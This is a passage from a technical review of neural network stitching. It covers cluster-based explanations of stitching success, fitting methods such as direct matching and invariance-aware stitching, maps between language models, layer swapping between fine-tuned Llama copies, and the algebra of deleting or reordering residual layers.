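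The intact digit network classified 97.8% of these images correctly. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when the colour network's lower layers were stitched in near the input, so by the usual standard the two networks are fully compatible. But the colour network might still pass on the outlines of the digits without using them. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by training a sender on plain patches of colour and stitching it into a network trained on greyscale digits. They fitted and tested the stitching layer on plain patches alone. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every boundary, classifying a red patch as "0", for instance, although nothing in the patch resembles a digit.

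They also stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that the correct answer for a picture of a 7 was "8". At the later boundaries the stitched network was as accurate as the original, and the same network could be stitched again with a different shift. A successful stitch therefore does not mean that two sets of activations hold the same information. If it did, the network's activations for a 7 would hold the same information as its activations for an 8, and the network could not tell the two digits apart.

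Larger networks gave similar results. The paper's "blocks" are groups of several layers of a ResNet-50, and the table gives the accuracy for a cut before each one:

| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final linear layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into birdsong | 15.40% | 19.00% | 25.00% | 46.20% | 75.60% | 88.40% | 77.98% |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.77% | 4.11% | 96.59% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.13% |
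| ImageNet into Stylized ImageNet | 58.39% | 58.61% | 61.53% | 65.31% | 70.43% | 74.34% | 60.18% |
| Stylized ImageNet into ImageNet | 10.61% | 11.23% | 17.60% | 30.26% | 45.45% | 49.17% | 76.13% |

The birdsong network identifies ten species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Its upper layers sorted photographs from ten ImageNet categories more accurately than they sorted birdsong, but only when the cut came just before the last layer. Smith and colleagues made the clustered noise without a sending network. They drew one random vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, made many noisy copies of each, and fed these to the stitching layer as if they were activations. From Block 3 upwards, the ImageNet network assigned nearly all of the copies to the intended category. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer helps with classification,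 so a network has to rely on shape.

The baselines allow only a rough comparison. A score of 100% means that vectors unrelated to any image can make the upper layers output all 1,000 categories. It does not mean that noise makes better activations than photographs, because the ImageNet network's 76.13% is its accuracy on real photographs, which are much harder to sort than tight clusters of noise.

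Smith and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a stitching layer on noise or with the wrong labels departs from the usual procedure. They did it to exclude any leak of information from the sender. Their colour-and-digit experiment is closer to normal use. Both networks in that experiment perform well on the images used for the comparison, but for different reasons, and the stitching penalty doesn't reveal the difference. Networks commonly learn such shortcuts from real data, and the experimenter may not know about them.

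### Why well-separated clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work largely because the activations form well-separated clusters, one for each category. A little linear algebra shows why this is enough. Let c_1, …, c_K be the centres of the sender's K clusters. Choose any activations t_1, …, t_K that the receiver's upper layers assign to categories 1 to K. If the centres are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), there is a matrix M with

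c_k M = t_k for every k.

The centres and the targets need no other relationship. Suppose there are three clusters, centred on (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Then M is the matrix whose rows are t_1, t_2 and t_3, and moving each row down by one place shifts all the labels. The clusters could come from photographs, colours or a random number generator. M maps points near c_k to points near t_k, so the stitched network is accurate as long as the clusters are tight and the upper layers give points near each t_k the same label as t_k itself.

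Random vectors are almost always linearly independent if there are no more of them than dimensions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations just before its final layer, which is more than enough dimensions for 1,000 categories. The stitching layer has less freedom near the input, because a 1×1 convolution must apply the same map at every position of a large grid with few channels. This may be why stitching with noise failed before Blocks 1 and 2, though Smith and colleagues also suggest that longer training might have helped.

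They checked the explanation by spreading out the noise clusters. In a digit network cut before Block 3, doubling the cluster radius from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0%. Accuracy fell as predicted, but the drop was small, probably because even wide clusters overlap little in a space with so many dimensions.

Restricting the map does not obviously solve the problem. Smith and colleagues trained a stitch from a colour network into a digit network with a penalty on large weights. A mild penalty left accuracy at 99.9% or more at every boundary. A stronger one broke some of these stitches, but it also damaged stitches from the colour network into itself, which should work perfectly.

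The cluster explanation also changes what the control with an untrained sender shows. In Bansal and colleagues' version, untrained lower layers failed at late boundaries, but untrained layers can keep categories apart on easier data. Smith and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of an untrained ResNet-18, and it recognised colours perfectly at every boundary. For greyscale digits, its accuracy was about 98% near the input and still 83% just before the final layer. A failed control therefore shows that random layers mix up the categories in that dataset, but it does not guarantee that a successful stitch from a trained network reflects shared information.

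Smith and colleagues also challenge the use of stitching to decide which of two networks has better lower layers. On the images where colour and digit agree, stitching the plain-colour network into the digit network raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the reverse stitch raised it from 68.6% to 98.5%. By this test, each network's lower layers appear better than the other's. This is partly because the stitching layer was trained on these images and the intact receivers were not. Even stitching the digit network into itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, and against this fairer baseline the colour network's advantage shrinks from 2.1 percentage points to 0.4. The problem affects Bansal and colleagues' comparisons less, since their receivers had trained on the same kind of images as the stitching layer.

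### What a successful stitch says about the contract

Under the assume-guarantee rule, a stitch into Q requires the translated activations to lie inside A(Q), but not inside G(Q). Balogh and Jelasity's detectors indicate that task-loss stitches mostly produce activations outside G(Q), and the high accuracy of those stitches places the activations inside A(Q). A(Q) is therefore much wider than G(Q), the set on which the receiver trained. High accuracy shows that the stitched activations met the weak assumption that the upper layers receive, for each category, some activation they assign to that category, but it does not show that the two networks encode the same information.

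A can be wider without covering most of the space outside G. To make clustered noise work, the stitching layer only needs to find one small region of A for each category.

The noise experiment also illustrates why a contract has to mention the original input. A noise vector has no original image, so its "right answer" is only a label the experimenter assigned.

### The dispute over failed stitches

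A failed stitch might be more informative than a working one, which proves little. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching can still provide evidence that two networks are *not* functionally similar. This seems reasonable, because a method that can work with almost any activations that have the right effect should fail only when the networks are very different. Smith and colleagues disagree, because when a stitch fails, we cannot tell whether no good linear map exists or whether the optimiser missed it.

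Experiments show that optimisers can miss good maps. Smith and colleagues refitted a poorly performing stitch from clustered noise into VGG19, a network without residual connections, using several starting points, and its accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. *Stitching for Neuroevolution* (2024), which joins networks to build better ones, reports that training on the task loss tended to fail when the activations at the two boundaries differed greatly in mean and variance. Training the stitching layers to reproduce the receiver's activations worked in such cases, because the gradients were much better behaved. The accuracy of the stitch between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 near the input also doubled when the researchers changed only the fitting procedure.

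Stitching can also fail because the sender is weak. When the lower layers of the network trained on Stylized ImageNet fed the upper layers of the ImageNet network, the combination never reached the ImageNet network's accuracy. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the sender's poor performance on its own task, which suggests that it separates the categories less well. If so, the failure reflects the quality of the sender's clusters and is little evidence of whether the networks rely on texture or shape.

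Balogh and Jelasity's position is defensible if the experimenter has tried hard to find the map. They started every task-loss fit from the direct-matching solution, which removes one common cause of failure. If several starting points and both fitting methods all give poor accuracy, the experimenter can fairly infer that no good map exists in the permitted family.

Even a well-founded stitching failure depends on the family of maps tested. In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) joined very low layers of image classifiers to very high ones, the direction in which Hernandez and colleagues' convolutional stitches had not worked. He resized the grids and used nonlinear adapters, some with a narrow middle layer to save computation. One stitched network, which joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a vision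 transformer, came close to the original models' accuracy on ImageNet. So when a simple map fails across a large gap, the sender's output may well still contain the information that the receiver needs.

Traft's result is useful for building new networks from old parts, but it is weak evidence of a shared interface. If the adapter replaces many skipped layers, it probably does some of their computation as well as translating between formats.

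### Stricter ways to fit and test a stitch

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as the remedy. They tested it on a benchmark that uses a linear classifier's accuracy as an independent measure of what the activations contain. They degraded the activations step by step and checked how closely each similarity measure tracked the classifier's accuracy. Direct matching was among the better measures in most of the tests. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for CKA. On ViT-Ti, a measure based on canonical correlations did better than direct matching, at 0.95 against 0.89.

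Its weakness is that it treats errors that matter to the upper layers the same as errors that don't. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, propose a fit that takes the upper layers into account without using the task's labels. Let a_l be the receiver's usual activations at boundary l, and b_l the activations at the same boundary in the stitched network. For a cut at boundary j, functional latent alignment minimises

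C_j ‖b_j − a_j‖ / ‖a_j‖ + … + C_k ‖b_k − a_k‖ / ‖a_k‖

where k is the last boundary before the output layer and the weights C_l add up to 1. The term for boundary j is direct matching, up to scale. The other terms penalise errors that grow as they pass through the upper layers. The formula leaves out the output itself, so that the stitching layer cannot simply learn which category to produce.

Athanasiadis and colleagues compared the methods on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. When they used the task loss to fit a stitch between two ordinary networks on these images, the stitched network gained resistance to attack that neither network had, but lost accuracy on unaltered images. The stitching layer had evidently learned something new instead of translating. Direct matching and functional latent alignment gave more stable results. The first version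 of the paper also revisited stitches between distant layers and concluded that their high similarity is a real property of the networks, not an artefact of fitting on the task. This conclusion differs from Balogh and Jelasity's account and is closer to Hernandez and colleagues' suggestion that late layers still hold what earlier ones need to pass on.

In a later version, the group reported that neither direct matching nor their own method solves the problem that Smith and colleagues found. They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with added coloured pixels that revealed the category, and it did barely better than chance on ordinary images. They then stitched this sender into a normal CIFAR-10 network, the receiver, and measured how closely the stitched network's outputs matched those of the intact receiver on images with the added pixels. Every fitting method gave high similarity at the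 deep boundaries. Every method could also use coloured pixels that were absent from both networks' training data.

Their new proposal, invariance-aware stitching, tests whether the two networks ignore the same things. It works as follows:

1. Take a training image x and a starting image of random noise.
2. Adjust the noise over 200 steps until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
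3. Fit the stitching layer on images like x′, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target.

Suppose the sender encodes only colour, and x is a 7 on a red background. Then x′ may be a red smudge with no digit in it. The sender produces the same activations for both images, but a receiver that recognises digits responds to them differently, so no stitching layer can reproduce both responses. Ordinary stitching does not run into this problem because its training images never include such a pair.

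With this procedure, the similarity between the coloured-pixel sender and the normal receiver quickly fell to chance level as the cut moved deeper. The senders also ranked in a plausible order. Similarity was highest when a network was stitched to itself, lower for a sender trained from a different seed, lower again for one trained by a different method, and lowest for the coloured-pixel sender. Reliance on unfamiliar pixels dropped sharply, often to nearly zero. Networks trained to resist adversarial images had looked similar to standard ones under ordinary stitching, but the new procedure revealed differences between them.

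The method does not help if the target is the correct label, because x′ keeps the label of x and the target does not depend on the receiver's response. No single choice of target worked best for every architecture. In one large vision transformer, using the receiver's output probabilities as the target failed even when the sender and receiver were the same network. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they note that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for judging the results.

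Invariance-aware stitching may also be too strict a test for someone who only wants to replace the lower layers. Images like x′ start as noise and may look nothing like a photograph, so a contract that covers only photographs would not require the two networks to agree on them. A replacement could fail the test and still work on every image the contract covers. But if the contract is also meant to hold for unfamiliar inputs, a difference in what the two networks ignore is a sign of possible failure that ordinary stitching accuracy does not reveal.

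## Joining and exchanging layers between language models

Two language models trained from different random weights need a map between their activations, as image classifiers do. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *NinaXander* that this is true even when the models have the same number of layers and activations per token, because each model learns its own coordinate system. But researchers have exchanged whole layers without a map between fine-tuned copies of a single model, which are copies trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

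### A common format built from anchors

If all networks could express their activations in one format, nobody would need a separate adapter for every pair. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, construct such a format without training anything at the join. They choose K fixed examples, called anchors, and run them through the network. They then describe every other input x by how closely its activations point in the same direction as those of each anchor:

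r(x) = [cos(e_x, e_1), …, cos(e_x, e_K)]

Here e_x is the activation vector for x, e_k is the vector for anchor k, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths).

A case with two activations and two anchors shows which differences between networks this removes:

| Space | x | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.60, 0.80) |
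| Rotated by 90° and doubled | (−8, 6) | (0, 2) | (−4, 0) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Original shifted by (1, 1) | (4, 5) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (0.91, 0.94) |
| Original with first activation doubled | (6, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.83, 0.55) |

A network that holds the same points rotated and twice as large produces the same r(x), so upper layers that take r(x) as input would work equally well with either network. A shift changes r(x), although many networks centre their activations in a normalisation step. Stretching a single activation also changes r(x). Centring doesn't correct this, but an affine stitching layer could. Relative representations therefore suit networks that differ by little more than rotation, reflection and overall scale. They also discard length, so (6, 8) and (3, 4) get the same description.

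Moschella and colleagues give evidence that real networks often come close enough. They compared about 20,000 English words that appear in both FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different data, using 300 words as anchors. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the relative ones.

They then joined text encoders to classifiers. Each of four encoders had been pretrained on a different language, and the classifier learned only from English reviews to tell good ratings from bad. The anchors were either English reviews with their machine translations or matching sentences from Wikipedia. These are the F1 scores out of 100 (F1 is a measure of classification quality that combines precision and recall):

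| Encoder | Ordinary activations | Relative, translated reviews | Relative, Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (no stitch) | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

With ordinary activations, the stitched classifiers did about as well as guessing. Relative representations recovered most of the performance for Spanish but much less for Japanese. The Wikipedia sentences have nothing to do with product reviews, so the results with them show that anchors need not resemble the task. The anchors do need to correspond across the two networks, a condition that *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) makes central to its account of the method.

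These joins come after a complete encoder and before a small classifier that was trained on relative representations from the start. The upper half of an existing language model was trained on ordinary activations, so it would need retraining before it could accept r(x). The anchors set a common format before the classifier is trained, so they do not show that existing models already share one. Moschella's thesis, *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), distinguishes this projection into a shared space from translating one network's activations directly into another's. Stitching two finished language models in the middle requires direct translation.

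### Affine maps between models of one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, translated between a smaller model A and a larger model B from the same family, trained on the same data. They fitted two affine maps together, T↑ from A's activations to B's and T↓ in the other direction, by minimising

‖T↑(h_A) − h_B‖² + ‖T↓(h_B) − h_A‖² + α‖T↓(T↑(h_A)) − h_A‖² + α‖T↑(T↓(h_B)) − h_B‖²

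averaged over tokens and activations, where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same token. The first two terms are direct matching. The other two penalise the maps for failing to undo each other, and the group set α to 1. They fitted the maps on 180,000 passages of web text from the OpenWebText collection. For a chosen boundary in A, they picked the boundary in B whose activations correlated best with A's.

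The table shows the average next-token loss, where lower is better. "A into B" means A supplies the lower layers and B the upper ones.

| Models | A alone | B alone | A into B | B into A | B to A and back to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

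Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the intact models, which is fair for GPT-2 but too favorable for the others. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so Gemma's increase from 2.36 to 3.28 means this probability is about 2.5 times lower on (geometric) average. All six stitched models also have a higher loss than both of their parents, though for GPT-2 small into medium the difference is only 0.01.

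The last column is weaker evidence of compatibility, although it looks more impressive. B's activations pass into A's smaller space and back, and B continues almost as before. The penalty terms trained the maps to make this round trip work, and it can work even if T↓ stores some of the information in directions that A's upper layers never use.

Even so, these results are harder to dismiss than the image stitches that worked with noise. Chen and colleagues used direct matching, so training couldn't select unusual inputs just because they had the right effect. Separate clusters don't easily explain the results either, because that explanation requires one linearly independent centre per category, and GPT-2 small has only 768 activations per token for a vocabulary of about 50,000. Task-loss matching might have found affine maps with lower losses.

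### Transferring probes, steering vectors and features

If two models encode the same things up to an affine map, tools built for one should work in the other. A probe is a vector w whose dot product with the activations gives a score, such as how likely the text is to be about sport. A steering vector v is a direction along which researchers push the activations to change the model's behaviour. The two need different rules, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out. A steering vector goes forwards through the matrix of the map from A to B. A probe has to read B's activations as if they were A's, so it uses the matrix M of the reverse map:

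w · (M h_B) = (Mᵀw) · h_B

The transferred probe is Mᵀw, with any constant shift added to the score. If the map is a pure rotation, the two rules give the same vector, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse.

Chen and colleagues moved probes from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M and tested them on eight datasets. An ordinary probe trained on the smaller model's activations did about as well in the larger model as one trained there. Probes restricted to a few selected features beat probes restricted to random features on most of the datasets, but had trouble with the programming language and human language datasets until the group retrained them.

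The features come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. To use an autoencoder from A in B, the group mapped B's activations down to A's space, applied the autoencoder and mapped the result back up. The results were poor without further training, with the share of unexplained variance rising from 11% to 39% for GPT-2, from 17% to 52% for Pythia and from 21% to 42% for Gemma. But the transferred autoencoder was a good starting point for training. For the Pythia pair, starting from it reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30–50% compared with training from scratch.

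Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to subject matter tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly to represent increasingly specific meanings.

The steering results vary even more. The group computed vectors that make Gemma-2 answer English prompts in another language, and counted how often it did. These are some of the results in the 9B model:

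| Language | Vector computed in the 9B model | Vector transferred from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The French row shows that the 9B model's own vector is not always a good standard for comparison. In the other rows, the transferred vector ranges from nearly as good as the model's own to useless. Chen and colleagues found that transferred vectors worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, probably because they fitted the map on very little Greek or Czech text. They offer a similar explanation for weak results when they steered chat versions of Gemma to follow formatting instructions. They took the steering vectors from the end of the prompt, near special markers that separate the turns of a chat, and the data used to fit the map contained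 none of those markers.

### Joins outside one family

Chen and colleagues proposed testing models from different families next. Kotama and colleagues went further and joined models with different architectures. They used Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer, and RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent network that carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of attending to all earlier tokens. Their adapter has an encoder and a decoder for each model. The encoders convert both models' activations into a shared representation of 4,096 numbers, and training brings the two encodings of the same token closer together. The decoders convert this representation back into either model's activations. The same adapter works for all 32 layers, with only the mean and scale changed at each boundary.

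This is the design with a common format in the middle, but the group used only two models, so the experiment doesn't show that a third could join without retraining the first two.

The joined models answered multiple-choice questions, and those whose text the group examined wrote grammatically. The model with 5 layers of Pythia below 27 of RWKV did not differ significantly in accuracy from RWKV alone. But no joined model matched Pythia, and their predictions became much worse on Wikipedia articles, which differed from the adapter's training text. The group had deliberately chosen favourable conditions. The two models have the same depth, width and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and their base versions were trained on the same collection of text.

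*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found that affine maps between the final activations of independently trained models preserved performance on classification and, in some cases, on text generation. The effect was confined to the last one or two layers and depended on compatible tokenizers. The paper concludes that this compatibility is a property of the output and not evidence of shared reasoning.

Linear algebra supports this conclusion. A language model computes its scores for the next token by multiplying its final activations h by a matrix W with one row per token. Suppose two models with the same vocabulary give the same scores, so that W_B h_B = W_A h_A. A vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of activations, so W_B normally has a pseudoinverse W_B⁺ that recovers h_B:

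h_B = W_B⁺ W_A h_A

A linear map between the final activations must therefore exist, however differently the two models computed them. A successful stitch at the last boundary shows little more than that the models make similar predictions. This argument doesn't explain the successful stitches in the middle of Chen and colleagues' models.

A single direction can sometimes be transferred between model families more easily than a full set of activations. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) transferred a direction associated with step-by-step reasoning from Qwen1.5 models to models of other families. The transfer worked about as well as transfer within a family or asking the receiving model to reason step by step. The map between models has to be accurate only for that direction, whereas a stitch has to be accurate for everything the upper layers use.

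Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, show how a map that looks accurate can fail. They translated activations from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M with a linear map and inserted them about two thirds of the way up the receiver, which had to answer questions that require combining several facts. The average cosine similarity between translated and normal activations was 0.97. The percentages below are the share of answers that contained the right one:

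| Activations at the boundary | Correct |
|---|---|
| The receiver's own | 8.8% |
| Translated | 0.3% |
| Translated, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated, from the wrong question | 0.6% |
| Random, with the normal length | 0.0% |

Part of the failure comes from training the map on activations scaled to length 1, which gave its outputs an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own activations. Correcting the length hardly helped. Even with a cosine of 0.97, the output has an error perpendicular to the correct vector and about a quarter as long. If most of the vector is the same for every token, the part that differs between questions could be almost entirely wrong. Activations from the wrong question did no worse than those from the right one (fourth row), which is consistent with this.

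This result comes from one pair of models on a task the receiver could barely do, and Zhang and Xin say it doesn't show that such transfer is impossible. It does not contradict Chen and colleagues, who kept the activations at their original scale and measured the loss on ordinary text. But it means that geometric similarity alone cannot establish that activations lie inside the receiver's set A.

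### Agreement is highest on ordinary text

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured how agreement between models depends on the input text. They compared 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, without fitting a map between them. For each model, they calculated how much its activations differed between the sentences in every pair from a set. They then took the rank correlation between two models' lists of differences. A score of 1 means the sentence pairs fall in the same order for both models, from most to least alike.

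In one experiment both models read the same text, but the text became progressively less like normal language:

| Text | Example of the change | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with one invented word | A noun, verb or adjective replaced | about 0.48 |
| Word lists | Real words, no sentence structure | 0.38 |
| "Jabberwocky" sentences | Normal structure, invented content words | 0.34 |
| Lists of invented words | Neither meaning nor structure | 0.31 |

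The two models agreed most on natural sentences. In a separate test, only one of them read altered text. Agreement fell from 0.47 to 0.44 when that model read paraphrases and to 0.22 when it read sentences with their words scrambled. The second drop shows that agreement depends on word order, but this test did not measure how well the models agree when both read scrambled text. The word lists are the relevant result for that question, and agreement fell less there.

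Even on natural text, the models agreed mostly on broad differences. Their agreement on randomly sampled web text was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Two models may both place a sentence about cooking far from one about tax law, yet disagree about which of two cooking sentences is nearer to a third. In another test, swapping who did what to whom ("the president advised the doctor") in one model's text barely changed the agreement, so on those sentences it probably came largely from shared words. Changes to negation reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18.

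Wu and Khosla measured similarity without stitching models together, so their scores don't show whether one model's layers would work with another's. But stitching also worked less well on unusual text. Chen and colleagues' map did badly on uncommon languages and probably on chat markers, and the joined Pythia and RWKV models did badly outside the adapter's training text. The models may really diverge on unusual text, or researchers may have fitted the maps on too little of it. Wu and Khosla's main comparison uses no fitted map, which suggests that at least some of the divergence is real. If separately trained models do share an interface, it seems to work best for ordinary text.

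### Exchanging layers between two fine-tuned copies

Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, needed no map because they started with copies of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in languages with little mathematical training data. They fine-tuned some copies on maths word problems in English to make "maths experts", and others on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, with no mathematics, to make "language experts". Each copy trained on only 30,000–40,000 examples.

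To decide which layers to exchange, the group looked at which weights had changed. The largest changes were in the first and last few layers of the language experts, and mainly in the second half of the maths experts. When the group reset the first five and last two of a maths expert's 32 layers to the original Llama weights, the expert kept its improvement in mathematics. Those layers could therefore come from another model.

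The exchange copies weights as follows:

1. Take the first three to five layers, and up to two of the last layers, from the language expert.
2. Take the middle layers from the maths expert.
3. Optionally, average the two experts' weights in one or two layers at each join.
4. Average the weights outside the layers, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors.

There is no stitching layer and no further training. The group tested the results on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages. They compared them with a "model soup", which averages all the weights of the two experts. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, over three experts of each kind or all nine ways of pairing them:

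| Language | Llama 3.1 | Language expert | Maths expert | Soup, best setting | Exchange, default setting | Exchange, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

The benefit is clear for Swahili and Telugu, where all nine default combinations beat both of their experts. It is negligible for Bengali, and in Japanese the maths expert did better on its own. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that their Japanese experts were weak. They report a 10% advantage over the experts and other merging methods across the four languages, but based on the averages in the table, the advantage over the soup is about 8%, and the comparison with the maths expert is mixed. MGSM has 250 problems per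 language, so chance can move one model's score by about three points. The group also chose the best settings by their scores on the same test, so the default column is more reliable.

In Swahili, TIES-merging, which removes conflicting weight changes before combining models, averaged 29.5, no better than the soup. Models trained on both datasets together averaged 32.1, about the same as the exchange. The best exchanged model scored 37.2 and the best jointly trained one 32.8, but the first was chosen from nine pairs and the second from only three runs. The exchange also slightly lowered the average in English, from 66.2 for the maths experts to 64.7.

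Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the outer layers may act as "natural language *interfaces*" to abilities in the middle of the model. They propose that Llama converts other languages into something close to English in its first layers and converts back in its last. The results fit this account, but they could also mean that the two experts had changed so little that one could exchange almost any of their layers. Putting the language expert's layers in the middle and the maths expert's at the ends would help to distinguish between these explanations.

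### Why a common ancestor supplies common coordinates

The two-neuron network Q from the stitching example, whose readout returns h₁ − h₂, shows why related networks can exchange layers. Suppose fine-tuning changes its first neuron from h₁ = max(0, x) to h₁ = max(0, 1.02x). For x = 3, Q's original readout then gives 3.06 instead of 3. Given activations from P, the copy of Q with swapped neurons, the same readout gave −3. Layers from the fine-tuned network work better in Q than layers from P because fine-tuning kept Q's coordinates, even though it slightly changed the function.

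Fine-tuning could also reorder the neurons, but this is unlikely because it moves the weights in small steps that mostly lower the loss. Each neuron's weights in Q are the negatives of those in P, so halfway between the two networks every weight is zero and the output is 0 for every input. Gradient descent that starts from a working network would have to raise the loss to cross such a region. This is also why a soup of fine-tuned copies can work when a soup of separately trained models usually fails.

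The paired models in Chen and colleagues' experiments learned from the same text but still needed a fitted map, since they had different widths and didn't start from common weights. Zhang and Xin cite a related finding by Cloud and colleagues that one model can pass on a trait to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. This happens mainly when both models come from the same or a closely matched base model.

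In terms of the assume-guarantee rule, the base model acts as an unwritten standard. Its lower layers produce a set of activations G₀ that its upper layers can work with. Brief fine-tuning moves each expert's activations only slightly away from G₀, and each expert's upper layers still work with activations near G₀. Layers from different experts therefore fit together without anyone having to specify the standard. Resetting the maths experts' outer layers to the original Llama weights tested this directly, and the fine-tuned middle layers still worked with activations from layers that had not been trained on the new data.

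It is less clear how much fine-tuning would break the exchange. Fine-tuning had changed the weights of Bandarkar and colleagues' experts very little. They classed a row of weights as more heavily changed if its average change per weight exceeded a threshold of only 0.00001 to 0.00002. Averaging the layers at the joins should help if the two sets of activations had drifted apart, but it brought no statistically significant benefit. The group expects averaging to become necessary after longer training or with larger steps, and leaves open the point at which experts would no longer recombine well.

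One could find that point by saving copies of the model throughout a long fine-tuning run and exchanging layers at each stage, both directly and with a fitted affine map. If the direct exchange failed but the map restored performance, the copies would differ mainly in their coordinates. If a carefully fitted map also failed, the lower layers would probably no longer provide the information the upper layers use.

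## What deletion and reordering do to a residual network

Deleting or reordering layers within a single network tests whether its different boundaries accept the same activations. In a residual network, the result partly reflects simple addition, because removing one layer's update leaves most of the running sum in place.

### Two residual layers

Take two residual layers that compute updates f and g, and feed them an input x. In the trained order f runs first, and the output is

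x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)).

Deleting g changes the output by g(x + f(x)), which is exactly the update that g wrote. Deleting f removes f(x) and also changes what g receives, so the total change is

f(x) + [g(x + f(x)) − g(x)].

The bracket is g's response to f's update. Running g first gives x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)). Both orders contain x, f(x) and g(x), so these cancel when we subtract one output from the other. Only the two responses remain:

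[g(x + f(x)) − g(x)] − [f(x + g(x)) − f(x)] ≈ g′(x)f(x) − f′(x)g(x)

The approximation replaces each response with a slope times a step, which is accurate when the updates are small. In a real network, g′(x) is a matrix of slopes, one for each pair of activations. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) derives the same expression, known as the Lie bracket, for the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer layer.

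For example, let f(x) = 0.1x, g(x) = 0.2x² and x = 1. In the trained order, f raises the sum to 1.1 and g adds 0.2 × 1.21 = 0.242. The "plain" column uses the same two functions without residual connections:

| | Residual | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained order | 1.342 | 0.002 |
| Reverse order | 1.320 | 0.020 |
| f deleted | 1.200 | 0.200 |
| g deleted | 1.100 | 0.100 |

With residual connections, deleting f changes the output by 0.142 and deleting g changes it by 0.242, while reversing the order changes it by only 0.022. The approximation gives 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the reversal. In the plain pair, deleting f makes the output a hundred times as large. This example somewhat exaggerates the difference, since a trained plain layer would not normally shrink its input so much. But the structural difference is real, because no part of the plain pair's original output remains as a term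 in the new one.

Reordering changes the output less than deletion does because each term in the change it causes multiplies one layer's update by the other's slope. If we make both f and g ten times smaller, the change from deletion falls to roughly a tenth of its previous size, but the change from reordering falls to about a hundredth (0.0002).

Reordering also does little harm if the layers are nearly independent, meaning that neither layer's output depends much on what the other writes. For example, one layer might read and write only colours and the other only shapes. However, a harmless swap doesn't prove independence, because the effects of each layer on the other can cancel. With f(x) = 0.1x and g(x) = 0.2x, both orders give 1.32 at x = 1, although each layer changes the other's output when it runs first. Mudarisov and colleagues distinguish this case from running both layers on the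 same input, which gives 1.3. The error from doing so is g′(x)f(x) to leading order, with no second term to cancel it.

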